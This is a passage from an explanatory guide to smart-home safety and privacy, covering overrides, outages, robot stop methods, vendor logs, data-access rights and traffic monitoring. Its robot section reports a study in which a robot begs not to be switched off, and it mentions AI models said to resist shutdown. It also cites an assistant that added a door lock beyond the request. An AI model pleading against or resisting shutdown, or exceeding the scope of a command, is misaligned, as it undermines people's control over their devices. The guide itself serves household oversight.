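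This is largely right as an argument against unplugging the speaker every day for privacy, because the precaution fails whenever someone forgets. A household can make forgetting less harmful by keeping the speaker unplugged until someone wants to use it. If they forget to plug it in, they lose some convenience but no privacy. A mechanical timer can cut the speaker's power every night without anyone having to remember, and a remote-controlled socket means nobody has to reach behind furniture. But if the socket is a smart plug that relies on an app, the household is trusting software again.

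Someone who never wants a speaker to hear bedroom conversations can keep it out of the bedroom, which takes even less effort than unplugging it.

The objection is weak when the control is meant to stop a dangerous action. People can benefit from being able to unplug a heater without doing it every evening, as long as they know that the plug is within reach and that pulling it works. One test is enough to establish that. One participant in the American study compared such controls to locking the doors at night, as a kind of insurance.

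Unplugging a device can have drawbacks. A camera without power won't record a burglary, and unplugging a speaker that is also the hub for lights or sensors may disable them too. It makes sense to find out what else stops working before relying on the plug.

### Thermostats that an energy company locked

An override can work for years and then stop working because another organisation has the right to withdraw it. This happened in Colorado on 30 August 2022, when the energy company Xcel locked the smart thermostats of about 22,000 customers for several hours. Xcel confirmed the number to the local television station Denver7, which reported it in *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. The date is from the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022).

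The customers had joined Xcel's AC Rewards programme, which gave them a $100 credit for signing up and $25 a year. In return, Xcel could adjust their thermostats on hot days to reduce demand for electricity. Customers could usually reverse the adjustment. That Tuesday, a unit at a power plant failed during a heatwave, and Xcel declared an emergency, which stopped customers from changing their thermostats back. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports that this hadn't happened before in the programme's six years.

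Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home when it was about 90°F (32°C) outside. The thermostat showed a message about an energy emergency and stayed at 78 or 79°F (26°C). He told Denver7 that they could normally override such messages and that he had no idea the company could lock them out. Other customers reported indoor temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C).

Nothing had malfunctioned. Xcel's website said that customers might be unable to override adjustments in rare emergencies, and the company stressed that the programme was voluntary. There is also a reasonable case for the lock. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026) explains that a utility can resort to rolling blackouts when demand exceeds supply. A house in a blackout has no air conditioning, so a thermostat stuck at 79°F is better for most people. Xcel's case is weaker on what customers understood.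 Talarico knew the thermostat only by what it had always allowed him to do, and nothing in that experience could have warned him about the lock.

Testing wouldn't have helped either. Someone who overrode every adjustment for six years would have succeeded each time, because the rule that removed the override had never come into effect. A household can discover such a rule only by reading the terms or asking the company. Terms differ between programmes. An Xcel sign-up page for Minnesota on GreaterGrid promises that customers can opt out of "any event, any time". Google's terms for Nest thermostats in British Columbia let owners override an adjustment at the thermostat or in the app, though they may lose their reward. AC Rewards was still among Colorado's programmes in June 2026, so anyone thinking of joining should ask whether any events are exempt from the opt-out and how quickly they can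 leave.

Pulling the plug would not have helped Talarico, because cutting the power can stop what a device is doing, but he wanted his device to do more. A household also needs another way to stay warm or cool, such as a fan that doesn't depend on the thermostat.

### Beds that needed the internet

In October 2025, a fault in a data centre left people unable to control their beds. Eight Sleep's smart bed, the Pod, heats and cools the sleeper with water and can adjust the temperature automatically. It relied on servers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. When the servers became unreachable, the beds kept their last setting, according to the AI Incident Database. One owner's bed was stuck at nine degrees above room temperature. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that other beds were stuck upright and that one woman had to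 unplug hers.

The Pod had buttons for changing the temperature without a phone, but *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* explains that they also needed an internet connection. It quotes an owner who woke up too hot, kept double-tapping the bed to cool it down, and didn't learn until morning why it hadn't responded. A button on the device would normally be a good fallback when the app fails, but the Pod's buttons depended on the same servers as the app.

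AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the outage from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, about fourteen and a half hours, with three separate periods of trouble. It began in the domain name system, which works like a directory, converting web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. Two copies of an Amazon program were updating the same directory entry. One had fallen behind and replaced a newer version with an old one. The other then deleted the old version as part of a clean-up, which left the entry empty. The software couldn't repair this itself, so engineers had to intervene.

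Owners reported that Ring cameras and Alexa speakers weren't working that night either, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025).

The accounts of individual beds come mostly from social media, but Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, acknowledged that the outage had disrupted users' sleep and apologised. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) reports that the company began releasing an "outage mode" for its app the next day. The quick release suggests that the beds had depended on the internet because of how the company designed the software, not because they needed a server to heat water. Owners can test whether the new mode works on their own beds.

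### Trying the house without the internet

Disconnecting the internet for half an hour shows which controls keep working during an outage of that length. The household should choose a time when nobody needs the connection for work, an alarm, a phone line or a medical device, and test with lamps rather than heaters where possible.

1. Switch on the devices to be tested, and schedule a lamp to turn off in ten minutes.
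2. Unplug the cable that brings the internet into the router, but leave the router and its Wi-Fi on.
3. Try the buttons on each device, then the app on a phone connected to the home Wi-Fi, then a spoken command.
4. Check whether the lamp turns off on time.
5. Switch off the router as well, and try the buttons again.
6. Reconnect everything and watch what the devices do.

The lamp test matters for the heater that someone wants off at ten. If the schedule is stored in the plug or on a hub in the home, the lamp should turn off without the internet. If it is stored on a vendor's server, the lamp will stay on, and so would the heater. An app that still works in step 3 is probably reaching the device directly over the home network. The app may show an old "on" or "off" state, so someone has to look at the device itself.

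Some devices can stop working without the internet and do no harm, such as a speaker that can't answer questions for an evening. But a device that heats, locks or moves should have at least one control that works offline, and everyone in the home should know which one it is.

The test doesn't fully reproduce a cloud outage. In October 2025, people's home connections were working but the servers weren't. A device may have an offline mode that starts when it loses Wi-Fi but not when a server returns errors. Some routers can block a single device's internet access while leaving it on the home network, which is a little closer to a real outage. A household still can't imitate every kind of server failure, and the fallback is still to unplug the device, if that is safe.

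A separate test should cover short power cuts. Some smart plugs return to "on" when electricity comes back, others stay off, and many let the owner choose in the app. For a heater, "off" is the safer choice, because the power may return when nobody is at home.

### How to stop a robot safely

A stop matters more for a robot, which can bump into people, drop things and fall over. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) shows why high reliability isn't enough. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Most may be harmless in a home, but someone needs to be able to interrupt the others.

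Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping a machine. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Stop category | What happens | Main advantage | Risk with a standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | It relies on the least software | The robot may collapse or topple |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, and then the motors lose power | The robot can sit or lie down first | It keeps moving until it has finished |
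| 2 | The machine stops under control, and the motors keep their power | The robot can keep its balance and hold a load | A software fault could make it move again |

An emergency stop under this standard has to be category 0 or 1, so the motors always end up without power. Category 0 is fine for most household machines. A robot vacuum that loses power stays where it is. A robot on a wide, wheeled base stays upright, although its arms may drop unless they have brakes.

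A two-legged humanoid is different because it stays upright by constantly adjusting the motors in its ankles, knees and hips. Without power, its joints can fold under its weight. Brakes that lock the joints don't necessarily help, because a rigid robot can tip over. If the robot weighs 30 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the energy available in a fall is about 265 joules (mass × gravity × height, or 30 × 9.8 × 0.9). A 10-kilogram sack would release the same energy by falling about 2.7 metres. Friction in the joints would absorb some of this energy, but a toddler or pet next to the robot could still be badly hurt.

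The safest way to stop a robot depends on the situation. If it is standing still with something strange on its screen, it is better to have the robot sit down before cutting the power. If its arm is pressing someone against a counter, a controlled stop that first completes a movement could make things worse, and one that keeps the motors powered might hold the person there. Some designs make the motors resist movement after a stop, so the robot sinks slowly.

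A one-touch control, the subject of a Chinese draft rule, is easy to use in a hurry, but the owner still has to know which kind of stop it triggers. The word "stop" in an app or on a button doesn't tell them. Before buying a robot, they can look in the manual for answers to several questions:

- Where is the stop control, and can someone reach it without stepping within range of the arms?
- Does it cut the power at once, or does the robot sit down first?
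- Does it work when the robot has lost its connection to the phone or the internet?
- What happens to an object that the robot is carrying?
- Can the owner cut off a remote operator immediately, and can the operator restart the robot afterwards?

If the manual doesn't explain what the robot does after a stop, the buyer should ask the manufacturer before letting the robot walk around. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that safety standards for humanoids working without barriers aren't ready, so a buyer can't assume that all models behave the same way after a stop. Koetsier also warns that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, not how it copes with children, pets and half-hidden objects.

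Robots need gentler testing than a lamp. Nobody should cut the power to a standing humanoid to test it. With children and pets in another room, the owner can try the stop while the robot is sitting, then while it slowly moves an arm with empty hands. The owner should ask the manufacturer whether it can stop safely while walking. With a robot vacuum, the owner can press its button during cleaning and then lift it to check that the wheels and brushes stop. A robotic lawnmower has blades, so nobody should lift it to test it unless the manual describes a safe way.

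### When a robot asks to stay on

A working off switch is useful only if people are willing to press it. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this willingness in *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interactants from Switching the Robot Off?* Participants in Germany spent a short time with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's schedule and playing a question game. The robot chatted in a friendly, personal way with some participants and kept to the task with others. Participants were then told they could switch it off if they wanted to.

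The robot told 43 of the 85 people in the analysis that it was afraid and begged them not to switch it off. Thirteen of them left it on. The other 30 switched it off but took about twice as long, on average, as people who had heard no plea. Of those who didn't switch it off, some felt sorry for it, and others said they left it on because it had asked them to or because they were afraid of doing something wrong.

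People hesitated longest when the robot had been businesslike and then suddenly objected, although the researchers had expected friendliness to make people more reluctant. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional outburst clashed with the impression these participants had formed. Surprise may therefore explain part of the delay. If so, an owner who has heard the same objection many times might react differently.

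The experiment probably overstates how hard it would be to stop a robot in an emergency. Participants had permission to leave the robot on, it wasn't doing any harm, and they may have wondered whether the plea was part of the test. Someone who sees a robot about to knock over a pan of boiling water has a much stronger reason to act. The robot also didn't prevent anyone from switching it off, unlike the AI models that some researchers say resisted shutdown in laboratory tests.

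A few seconds' hesitation before switching off a robot can matter when it is moving. Manufacturers could cause that hesitation with a sad face, a whimper or a question such as "Are you sure?", without making the robot plead for its life. Buyers can check what a robot does when someone turns it off, and whether they can disable any such response. It also helps if everyone in the household, including children old enough to understand, practises switching the robot off on an ordinary day, so they can learn that it comes back on afterwards and that they don't need its agreement.

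## Finding out what the system did and what it sent

Finding out why a heater was still on at midnight means checking what the assistant heard, what command it passed on and whether the smart plug switched. The household may also want to know what its speaker has been sending to other companies. The quickest place to look is the vendor's record. A formal request for data takes weeks, and monitoring the home network requires a computer and some patience, but both can reveal things the record leaves out.

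### The vendor's record

Alexa's history is in the Alexa app, under More and then Alexa Privacy. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains that the history holds voice recordings, Amazon's transcripts of them, and typed requests. Amazon may group related requests into one "chat", so a command about the heater can appear within a longer exchange. The equivalent for Gemini for Home is Home History. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, the owner opens it in the Google Home app by tapping their profile picture, then Home settings, Privacy and Home History.

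For the heater, the transcript is the most useful entry. If someone said "turn the heater off at ten" and the transcript has "on" instead of "off", the fault was in the speech recognition. If the words are right, the fault came later, perhaps in the model's interpretation or in the link to the plug maker's server. The transcript can't show whether the plug switched, but the plug's own app may have a history that does. Comparing the two is often enough to decide which company to call.

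Home History doesn't include everyone's requests. Google stores a person's requests there when Voice Match, which recognises people by their voice, is on. It can't offer a history to guests it doesn't recognise, and it turns the history off by default for teenagers and locks it off for younger children. If a visiting cousin told the speaker to leave the heater on, there may be no entry that anyone in the home can read.

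Using a device by hand may leave no entry either. When someone turns the dial of a Nest thermostat, the data doesn't appear in My Activity, the page where Google account holders review what they have done. The same is true of Nest cameras, doorbells, alarms and locks. Google collects this data even when the activity controls are off, and deletes it when the owner deletes the account.

Camera footage has a similar gap between what the owner can see and what the company holds. Android Authority notes that owners without a subscription can view three hours of event previews from a Nest camera. Google publishes no specific details about how long raw footage may stay on its servers.

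An Echo also shows a blue light when it is sending audio, and the owner can use the app's settings to add a short tone that is easier to notice from across the room. If the tone sounds unexpectedly, the household can note the time and look it up in the history. The tone is particularly useful with Alexa+, because Amazon turns on Follow-Up Mode when a customer joins.

All of these records come from the vendor the household is checking. A log can expose a misheard command, because the vendor has no obvious reason to invent one. An empty log is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the vendor has nothing to display for that hour.

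### What deletion leaves behind

Alexa owners can have Amazon delete their history automatically after 3 or 18 months, or they can choose not to save recordings. With the second option, Amazon deletes the audio once it has processed the request but still keeps the text for 30 days after the last exchange in that chat, unless the owner deletes it sooner.

Some Echo owners used to have a stronger option, a setting called Do Not Send Voice Recordings that kept their spoken commands on the device (Jackson, 2025, *Do You Hear What I Hear?*). Amazon withdrew it on 28 March 2025 and moved those owners to the setting that deletes recordings after processing. They can still choose how long Amazon keeps their recordings, but they can no longer make a request without sending Amazon a recording.

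Deleting a recording also doesn't necessarily delete what Amazon derived from it. Suppose someone tells Alexa every night to turn the heater off, and later deletes a year of recordings and transcripts. Amazon may still keep records of the actions Alexa took, because reminders and shopping lists would otherwise disappear along with the requests that created them. But even without the recordings, a list of the times when a bedroom heater was turned off shows roughly when its owner goes to bed.

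Amazon also says that it may keep using systems it has trained on a customer's data after deleting the data. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model using many examples, so the model has no separate entry for one person's request that Amazon could remove. Deletion may also leave copies that Amazon no longer links to the customer, transcripts attached to any problem the customer reported, and information held by the developers of Alexa skills, which are add-on services from other companies.

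Google explains that a Nest thermostat keeps sending data, along with the home's internet address, even after the owner deletes the account. To stop this, the owner has to disconnect the thermostat from the Wi-Fi.

Deletion is still worth doing, because it limits what a former partner or a thief could read after getting into the account. But it also destroys the household's own evidence, so anyone trying to find out why a routine failed should save a copy of the relevant entries first. Deleting in the app is better than deleting by voice, since Amazon warns that Alexa may not interpret or carry out a spoken deletion request correctly.

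### Google's longer retention of Gemini chats

In November 2026, Google began keeping Gemini app conversations for around two months when the user has turned history off, according to its *We’re updating controls in the Gemini app*. Clubic's *Gemini gardera vos chats temporaires deux mois au lieu de 72 h* reports that the previous period was 72 hours and that Google didn't explain why it needed about twenty times as long. Google says it uses these chats to respond to the user, process feedback and protect itself, its users and the public.

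The same update gave users separate settings for chat history and for training. Until then, anyone who wanted to keep their old chats also had to let Google train its models on them.

The change doesn't appear to cover smart speakers. Google's announcement mentions only the Gemini app. The August 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists everything that counts as a Gemini app, including the website, the phone apps, the Chrome browser and some car systems, but not Gemini for Home. In June 2026, Gemini for Home had its own rule, under which Google kept requests for up to 24 hours when Home History was off.

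| Service | With history on | With history or recording storage off |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, if the owner chooses it | Audio deleted after processing, text kept for 30 days after the last exchange in a chat |
| Gemini for Home, June 2026 terms | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Up to 24 hours |
| Gemini app, before the change | 18 months by default | 72 hours |
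| Gemini app, after the change | 18 months by default | About two months |

The distinction is easy to miss because people can also control lights and heating through the Gemini app on a phone. With history off in both places, Google would keep the command "turn off the bedroom heater" for up to a day if someone said it to the kitchen speaker, and for about two months if they said it to the app. The one-day limit for speakers predates the November change, so owners should check that it still applies.

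Google keeps some conversations much longer than any of these periods. Human reviewers read a portion of Gemini app chats, and Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history. Clubic points out that rating a reply with a thumbs up or down can send the last 24 hours of chats along with the rating. Reviewers may also read exchanges with Gemini for Home, though Google says it shares audio and video with them only if the user separately agrees.

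### Asking for the data under European law

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union the right to find out whether a company is processing their personal data and to get a copy of it. The company must also explain why it uses the data, who receives it, how long it keeps it and, if the data didn't come from the person, where it came from.

A request takes a few steps:

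1. List the companies involved. For the heater, these are the assistant's vendor and the maker of the plug.
2. Download whatever the vendor offers automatically. Nest's *Privacy FAQ*, for example, describes an archive with readings from thermostats, smoke alarms and cameras, and a record of how people used the devices and the app.
3. Write to the company's privacy contact for anything that is missing. The letter should cite Article 15, identify the account and the device, and give the dates that matter.
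4. Ask by name for recordings, transcripts, device logs, conclusions that the company has drawn about the person, and the recipients of the data.
5. Prove identity if the company has reasonable doubts about it.
6. Wait up to one month. The company can take two more if the request is complex, but it must say so within the first month.

The first copy is free. If the company refuses or ignores the request, the person can complain to their national data protection authority.

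This right belongs to the person the data is about, whoever owns the device, so a lodger can ask about their own recordings without going through the main account holder. In practice, the request may fail if the company can't tell which recordings are the lodger's. The company may also leave out parts of a recording to protect other people who were talking.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives a separate right to anyone who owns, rents or leases a connected product. Under Article 4, they can ask for the data that the product generates and that its maker can readily obtain, such as temperature readings or the times when a plug switched, whether or not the data is personal. The company must provide it free of charge, without undue delay and in a format that a computer can read. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also let users access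 this data directly, where relevant and technically feasible.

The Data Act isn't meant to cover the content of recordings, or conclusions a company draws from the readings with its own complex software. Small manufacturers are largely exempt. If the data would reveal someone else's habits, such as when a lodger comes home, the owner needs a legal basis under the GDPR to receive it.

The two rights work best together. For the heater, an Article 15 request could return the transcript and the time the assistant processed it. A Data Act request to the plug's maker could return a list of switching times. If the transcript is correct and the list shows no entry at ten, the command got lost between the two companies.

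A company may not answer an access request properly. *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann, 2020) reports on requests sent to the vendors of 225 mobile apps in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, 19% to 26% of the vendors couldn't be reached or didn't reply, and 15% to 53% of the requests succeeded. The success rate fell between the time the GDPR took effect and the end of the study. Many of these vendors were presumably much smaller than Amazon or Google, so the figures may be a better guide to how the maker of a cheap smart plug would respond.

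Companies can also be too willing to answer. Di Martino and colleagues (2019) tested access requests made in another person's name and obtained personal data from 15 of 55 organisations. A former partner who knows a household member's email address and date of birth might therefore get hold of the system's history. Identity checks are a nuisance for the person making a request, but they protect that person's data from impersonators.

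### Watching the traffic with IoT Inspector

A household that doesn't want to rely on the vendor can measure what data leaves the home. IoT Inspector, a free program from university researchers, does this with an ordinary computer. "IoT" stands for "internet of things", a common term for everyday devices with an internet connection.

A computer on the home network doesn't normally see the traffic between a speaker and the router. IoT Inspector gets around this by using a weakness in the address resolution protocol (ARP), which devices use to find one another on a local network. Each device keeps a list that matches network addresses to hardware, and updates it when a message arrives with new information, which the protocol doesn't verify.

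According to *IoT Inspector* (Huang, Apthorpe and colleagues, 2019), the program lists the devices it finds, and the user ticks the ones to monitor. Every two seconds, it sends two messages for each monitored device. One makes the device treat the user's computer as the router, and the other makes the router treat the computer as the device. The device and the router then send their traffic for each other to the computer, which records the details and passes the traffic on. This technique is called ARP spoofing, and attackers use it too. It slows the connection slightly, and with 50 monitored devices the messages take up about 54 kilobytes a second.

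The program reports which servers a device contacts, where they are, when it contacts them and how many bytes go each way. This traffic metadata doesn't include the content a device sends, such as audio or video, because most devices encrypt it. In 2019, 46 of the 53 vendors in the study used the standard form of encryption on their devices, though several popular ones used outdated versions.

The addresses a device contacts can be revealing even without the content it sends. Researchers found that smart televisions from 14 of 19 makers contacted advertising or tracking services, and counted about 350 such addresses. Someone who finds one of these addresses in their own television's traffic learns that it contacts such a service, which the viewing history in its menu is unlikely to show.

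IoT Inspector came out on 10 April 2019, and 4,322 people had installed it by the time Huang and colleagues wrote their paper. In the data up to 5 May, only a quarter of users had collected at least 2.8 hours of traffic. An hour or two is long enough to see some of the companies a speaker contacts while idle, but a daytime session would miss an upload at night.

The current version, IoT Inspector 3, runs on Linux, Windows 11 and Macs with Apple's own processors. Its website gives both January and April 2025 as the relaunch date and still has a waiting list, although the code is public. The program can show, for example, that a speaker sent two megabytes at three in the morning. According to the website, users can see whether devices send data when they are not supposed to, but users have to decide for themselves what a device is supposed to send, and they may have no way of telling a fault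 report from a recording.

Simpler tools show less. Many routers list how much data each device uses. Pi-hole, free software that people often run on a small spare computer, records the internet addresses that devices look up, but not how much they send. A device can avoid it by using another lookup service. None of these tools will catch what a device sends over its own mobile connection.

Monitoring also exposes the people at home. A record of when the television is on shows when someone is in, and the person running the program may be the one others are worried about. Huang and colleagues designed the program not to upload traffic from phones and computers to their servers, but this protects members of the household from the researchers more than from each other. Everyone in the household should know about the monitoring and agree to it.

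### An hour of speech in bytes

Someone who mutes a speaker can partly check whether it is still sending their conversation by looking at its network traffic, because speech takes up a predictable amount of data.

A common format for speech takes 16,000 samples a second at two bytes each, which is 32,000 bytes a second or about 115 megabytes an hour. Speech compressed to 24 kilobits (3,000 bytes) a second still sounds clear and takes about 11 megabytes an hour. If the device turned the speech into text, it would need far less, since an hour of talk at 150 words a minute and six characters a word, including the space, is 54,000 characters.

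| One hour of continuous speech | Size |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed audio | 115 MB |
| Audio at 24 kilobits a second | 11 MB |
| Audio at 6 kilobits a second, rough but intelligible | 2.7 MB |
| Plain text | 54 kB |

The test takes two separate hours with the speaker muted, the first in a silent room and the second with someone talking or the radio on. The silent hour gives a baseline, since a speaker exchanges some data with its vendor even when nobody is using it. The household then compares how much data the speaker sent in each hour, because music and software updates mostly add to the amount it receives.

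If the speaker sends 300 kilobytes an hour, it can't be sending the conversation as continuous audio, because 300 kilobytes holds only 100 seconds of speech at 24 kilobits a second. But 300 kilobytes of text could hold a transcript of more than five hours of talk. Low traffic therefore doesn't rule out a transcript, which would reveal almost everything that was said.

It doesn't rule out a delayed upload either. A device could store compressed audio and send it the following night, or record only when it detects certain words. Monitoring for several days makes a large delayed upload easier to spot, but a small one could still go unnoticed in the normal traffic.

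A jump of 11 megabytes in the second hour would be a reason to unplug the speaker and ask the vendor for an explanation. It wouldn't prove that the speaker was recording, because it might have sent a large fault report during that hour. Repeating both hours on another day would show whether traffic rises again when people talk.

The test works best as a check on the manufacturer's description. Amazon says the Echo's mute button disconnects power to the microphones. If that is true, a muted speaker has nothing to transcribe or store. Flat traffic is consistent with Amazon's account but can't confirm it, while a clear, repeatable rise would contradict it.

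### What people do after seeing a report

A report on network traffic is useful only if it changes what people believe or do. In *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied whether such reports do so, with 35 people who saw traffic from their own homes and 132 who saw a made-up report online.

Khatun and colleagues based both studies on expectation-confirmation theory, which tries to explain why people keep using a technology they already have. According to the theory, people compare their experience with their earlier expectations. If the experience confirms the expectations, they are more satisfied, and satisfied people intend to keep using the technology. The studies applied this to the expectation that a device and the companies behind it handle personal data in the user's best interests.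 They also added a response that the theory doesn't cover, keeping the device but blocking some of its communications.

For the home study, the researchers contacted everyone on IoT Inspector's waiting list. Before seeing their report, participants answered one question about whether their devices kept their best interests in mind and one about internet privacy in general. After at least five minutes with the report, they rated three statements on a seven-point scale, about whether their expectations had been confirmed, whether the benefits of their devices made up for the risks of giving away information, and whether they meant to keep using them. The second statement was the measure of "satisfaction", so that measure is weak evidence of whether people liked the device. Participants could also tick communications they would want to block.

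Only 35 of the 152 people who completed the first survey completed the second. The two groups had given similar answers at the start, but the people who stayed may still have been unusually interested.

The online study used paid volunteers in the United States with an average age of 49. Each named the smart speaker, television or camera they used most, then watched a progress bar that seemed to show an analysis of their network, followed by a fictitious report. Every report showed the same traffic to the manufacturer (842 kilobytes sent). Half also showed a little advertising traffic (90 kilobytes sent), and the other half showed much more (1.2 megabytes). The researchers revealed the deception at the end, and nobody withdrew their data.

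The table shows how strongly the answers were linked. A value of 0.4 means that people who score one standard deviation (a typical difference between people) higher on the first measure tend to score 0.4 standard deviations higher on the second.

| Link | 35 people at home | 132 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Trust beforehand and confirmed expectations | 0.885 | 0.469 |
| Confirmed expectations and satisfaction | 0.409 | 0.443 |
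| Satisfaction and intention to keep using devices | 0.395 | 0.546 |
| Satisfaction and willingness to block | −1.263 | 0.140 (could be chance) |
| Concern about data collection and willingness to block | Not measured | 0.409 |

The first three links fit the theory in both studies. People who had trusted their devices were more likely to feel that the report confirmed their trust, people who felt this were more likely to be satisfied, and satisfied people were more likely to want to keep their devices. Once the researchers accounted for satisfaction, confirmed expectations had no clear direct link with keeping or blocking.

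The studies differ on who wanted to block. At home, people who thought the benefits outweighed the risks wanted to block less. Online, that judgement made no clear difference, and the people who wanted to block were those already uneasy about how much companies collect. Khatun and colleagues suggest that blocking may have felt more consequential at home, where it could stop a real device from working. They also suggest that differences between the two groups of people may have played a part, but they tested neither explanation.

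A simpler possibility is that concern about collection mattered just as much at home, but the home study didn't measure it. Its questions covered only privacy on the internet in general, while the online study had four questions about companies collecting personal information. The value of −1.263 is also unusually large for this kind of statistic, which is a reason not to rely on it in a sample of 35.

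The home study's question about expectations is also ambiguous, because someone who expected a device to behave badly and then saw it do so could agree that most of their expectations had been confirmed. At the start, 15 of the 35 participants disagreed that their devices kept their best interests in mind, and 28 later agreed with the statement about expectations. In the online study, the same statement fitted poorly with the others on its scale, and the researchers dropped it.

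A household may be unsurprised by a report because it is well informed or because it has given up. About 60% of the online participants in each group said that the report matched their expectations. But 11 of those who saw heavy advertising traffic were resigned to it, compared with 4 of those who saw little. One wrote, "We are almost never given a choice but to accept their terms of service." Among those who saw little advertising traffic, 16 were relieved that it was less than they had feared.

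Outright distrust was more common with heavy advertising traffic (12 people against 7), but the difference could be due to chance. The amount of advertising traffic also had no clear effect on how people weighed benefits against risks. Khatun and colleagues write that revealing the traffic damaged satisfaction, but their results don't establish this, because at home they measured satisfaction only afterwards, and online every group saw a report.

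Participants also had little information to help them judge what their devices had sent. One couldn't see why their Echo would transfer 842 kilobytes in ten minutes. That much data could hold less than five minutes of compressed speech or the text of more than 15 hours of speech, and the report gave no way to tell which was closer to what the Echo had sent.

Both studies recorded what people said they would do, and neither checked later whether anyone blocked anything or stopped using a device. The home study also didn't keep each person's report alongside their answers, so it can't show whether the people who wanted to block had seen worse traffic. Google partly funded the research, though the researchers say it had no influence on the design or the results.

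### Six weeks with Aretha

Spending five minutes with a report is very different from living with one. In an earlier trial, which Khatun and colleagues describe as the closest to their own work, three households spent six weeks with Aretha, a system that showed them the actual traffic from their own devices. Seymour and colleagues (2020) built Aretha as a technology probe, an unfinished tool that researchers put in homes to learn what people do with it and what they would want instead.

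Aretha combined the traffic display with short lessons on what the data meant and a way to block unwanted connections. The lessons addressed the difficulty the online participants had with their reports, since a list of servers means little to someone who doesn't know what they are for. Over the six weeks, the households adapted to the tool, found their own ways of using its controls and suggested others.

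Three households are too few to show how most people would respond, and unlike ordinary buyers of smart speakers, they had researchers on hand. But the trial gave them time to see the same device on quiet and busy days. Someone who has watched their television's traffic for a month is better able to notice a change than someone who looks for half an hour on the day they install the program.

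## Limiting what the system can do

A household can also restrict what a device can do, which helps even against failures that no test has revealed. For example, a speaker with no access to the front door lock can't unlock the door, even if it misinterprets a command. The table lists the main limits, roughly from easiest to hardest to set up.

| Limit | What it prevents | What stops working | How it fails |
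|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the device offline | Remote commands, uploads and faulty updates | Remote control, alerts and security fixes | Someone connects it later |
| Narrow permissions and a spending limit | Use of accounts and devices that the assistant can't reach | Requests that need them | A new feature or linked account brings the access back |
| A PIN or confirmation | Accidental or casual commands for risky actions | Hands-free use | Others overhear the PIN, or people approve without reading |
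| A separate network | Easy access from a hacked device to the family's computers | Some direct control from phones | The device can still send data to its vendor |
| Blocked destinations | Contact with chosen servers | Sometimes updates or rarely used functions | The vendor moves the traffic to an address that the device needs |
| Local processing | Sending recordings away for interpretation | Some services, and some accuracy | The household has to maintain the equipment |

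### Leaving a device offline

The simplest limit is to skip the Wi-Fi setup. An oven with knobs bakes just as well without an account, and a voice assistant can't switch it on after mishearing a sentence. It also can't receive a faulty update like the one Samsung fridge owners complained about. The family gives up preheating the oven from work, alerts about a door left open, and security fixes, though the fixes matter much less on a device that nobody can reach over a network.

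Some products are of little use offline. *Is Your Kettle Smarter Than a Hacker?* (2024) examined 41 home devices and found that 21 had no local connectivity, so their apps depended on the vendor's servers. A buyer can see what still works by using the device offline for a few days before the return period ends. Taking a device offline later is harder, because it may have stored the Wi-Fi password, and anyone with the app might reconnect it.

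### Permissions and spending limits

An assistant's permissions determine which accounts and devices it can use. Older assistants with fixed commands usually used a permission only when someone said the right phrase. Permissions matter more with a language model because it may use them to fill in a vague request, as IoTGPT did when it added a door lock to an instruction about saving energy. It is therefore safer to link only the devices people control by voice, and to leave out messaging and shopping unless someone needs them.

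Permissions can be coarser than a household would like. Someone who links a lock to check it from bed may also have allowed the assistant to open it. Somebody can also restore access that the household had removed by tapping "Allow" to get on with setting up a new feature.

Shopping is an easy function to limit first. In January 2017, a six-year-old in Texas asked her family's Echo for a dollhouse, and it ordered one. Liptak reports in *Amazon's Alexa started ordering people dollhouses after hearing its name on TV* (2017) that a presenter in San Diego then repeated her words on air. Viewers complained that their own speakers had tried to place orders. Turning off voice purchasing would have prevented both problems.

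A family that wants to shop by voice can use a payment card with a low limit. With $50 on a prepaid card, a misunderstanding can cost at most $50, whatever the assistant's software does. The cap fails if the shopping account has a second card as a backup.

### A PIN or a confirmation

Actions that are hard to undo, such as unlocking a door or sending a message, should have an extra step. Alexa and Google's assistant can ask for a spoken PIN before unlocking a door. There are 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, so a television or a dinner conversation is very unlikely to produce the right one. A yes-or-no question gives less protection. The Echo in Portland asked for confirmation, then took a stray word as agreement.

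Anyone nearby can hear a spoken PIN, and children learn it quickly. Other ways to unlock the door, such as a tap in the app or a routine that runs when a particular phone comes home, may not require the PIN, so the household should test each one separately.

Confirming an action on a phone avoids saying a code aloud, and the phone can show exactly what the assistant is about to do. But people who have to approve every change to a lamp will soon approve everything without reading it. It is better to require confirmation only for the few actions that could cause harm, and to treat opposite actions differently. Turning an oven on needs approval, but turning it off rarely does. Locking a door is usually harmless too, but it can shut out someone who is in the garden without a key.

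### A separate network

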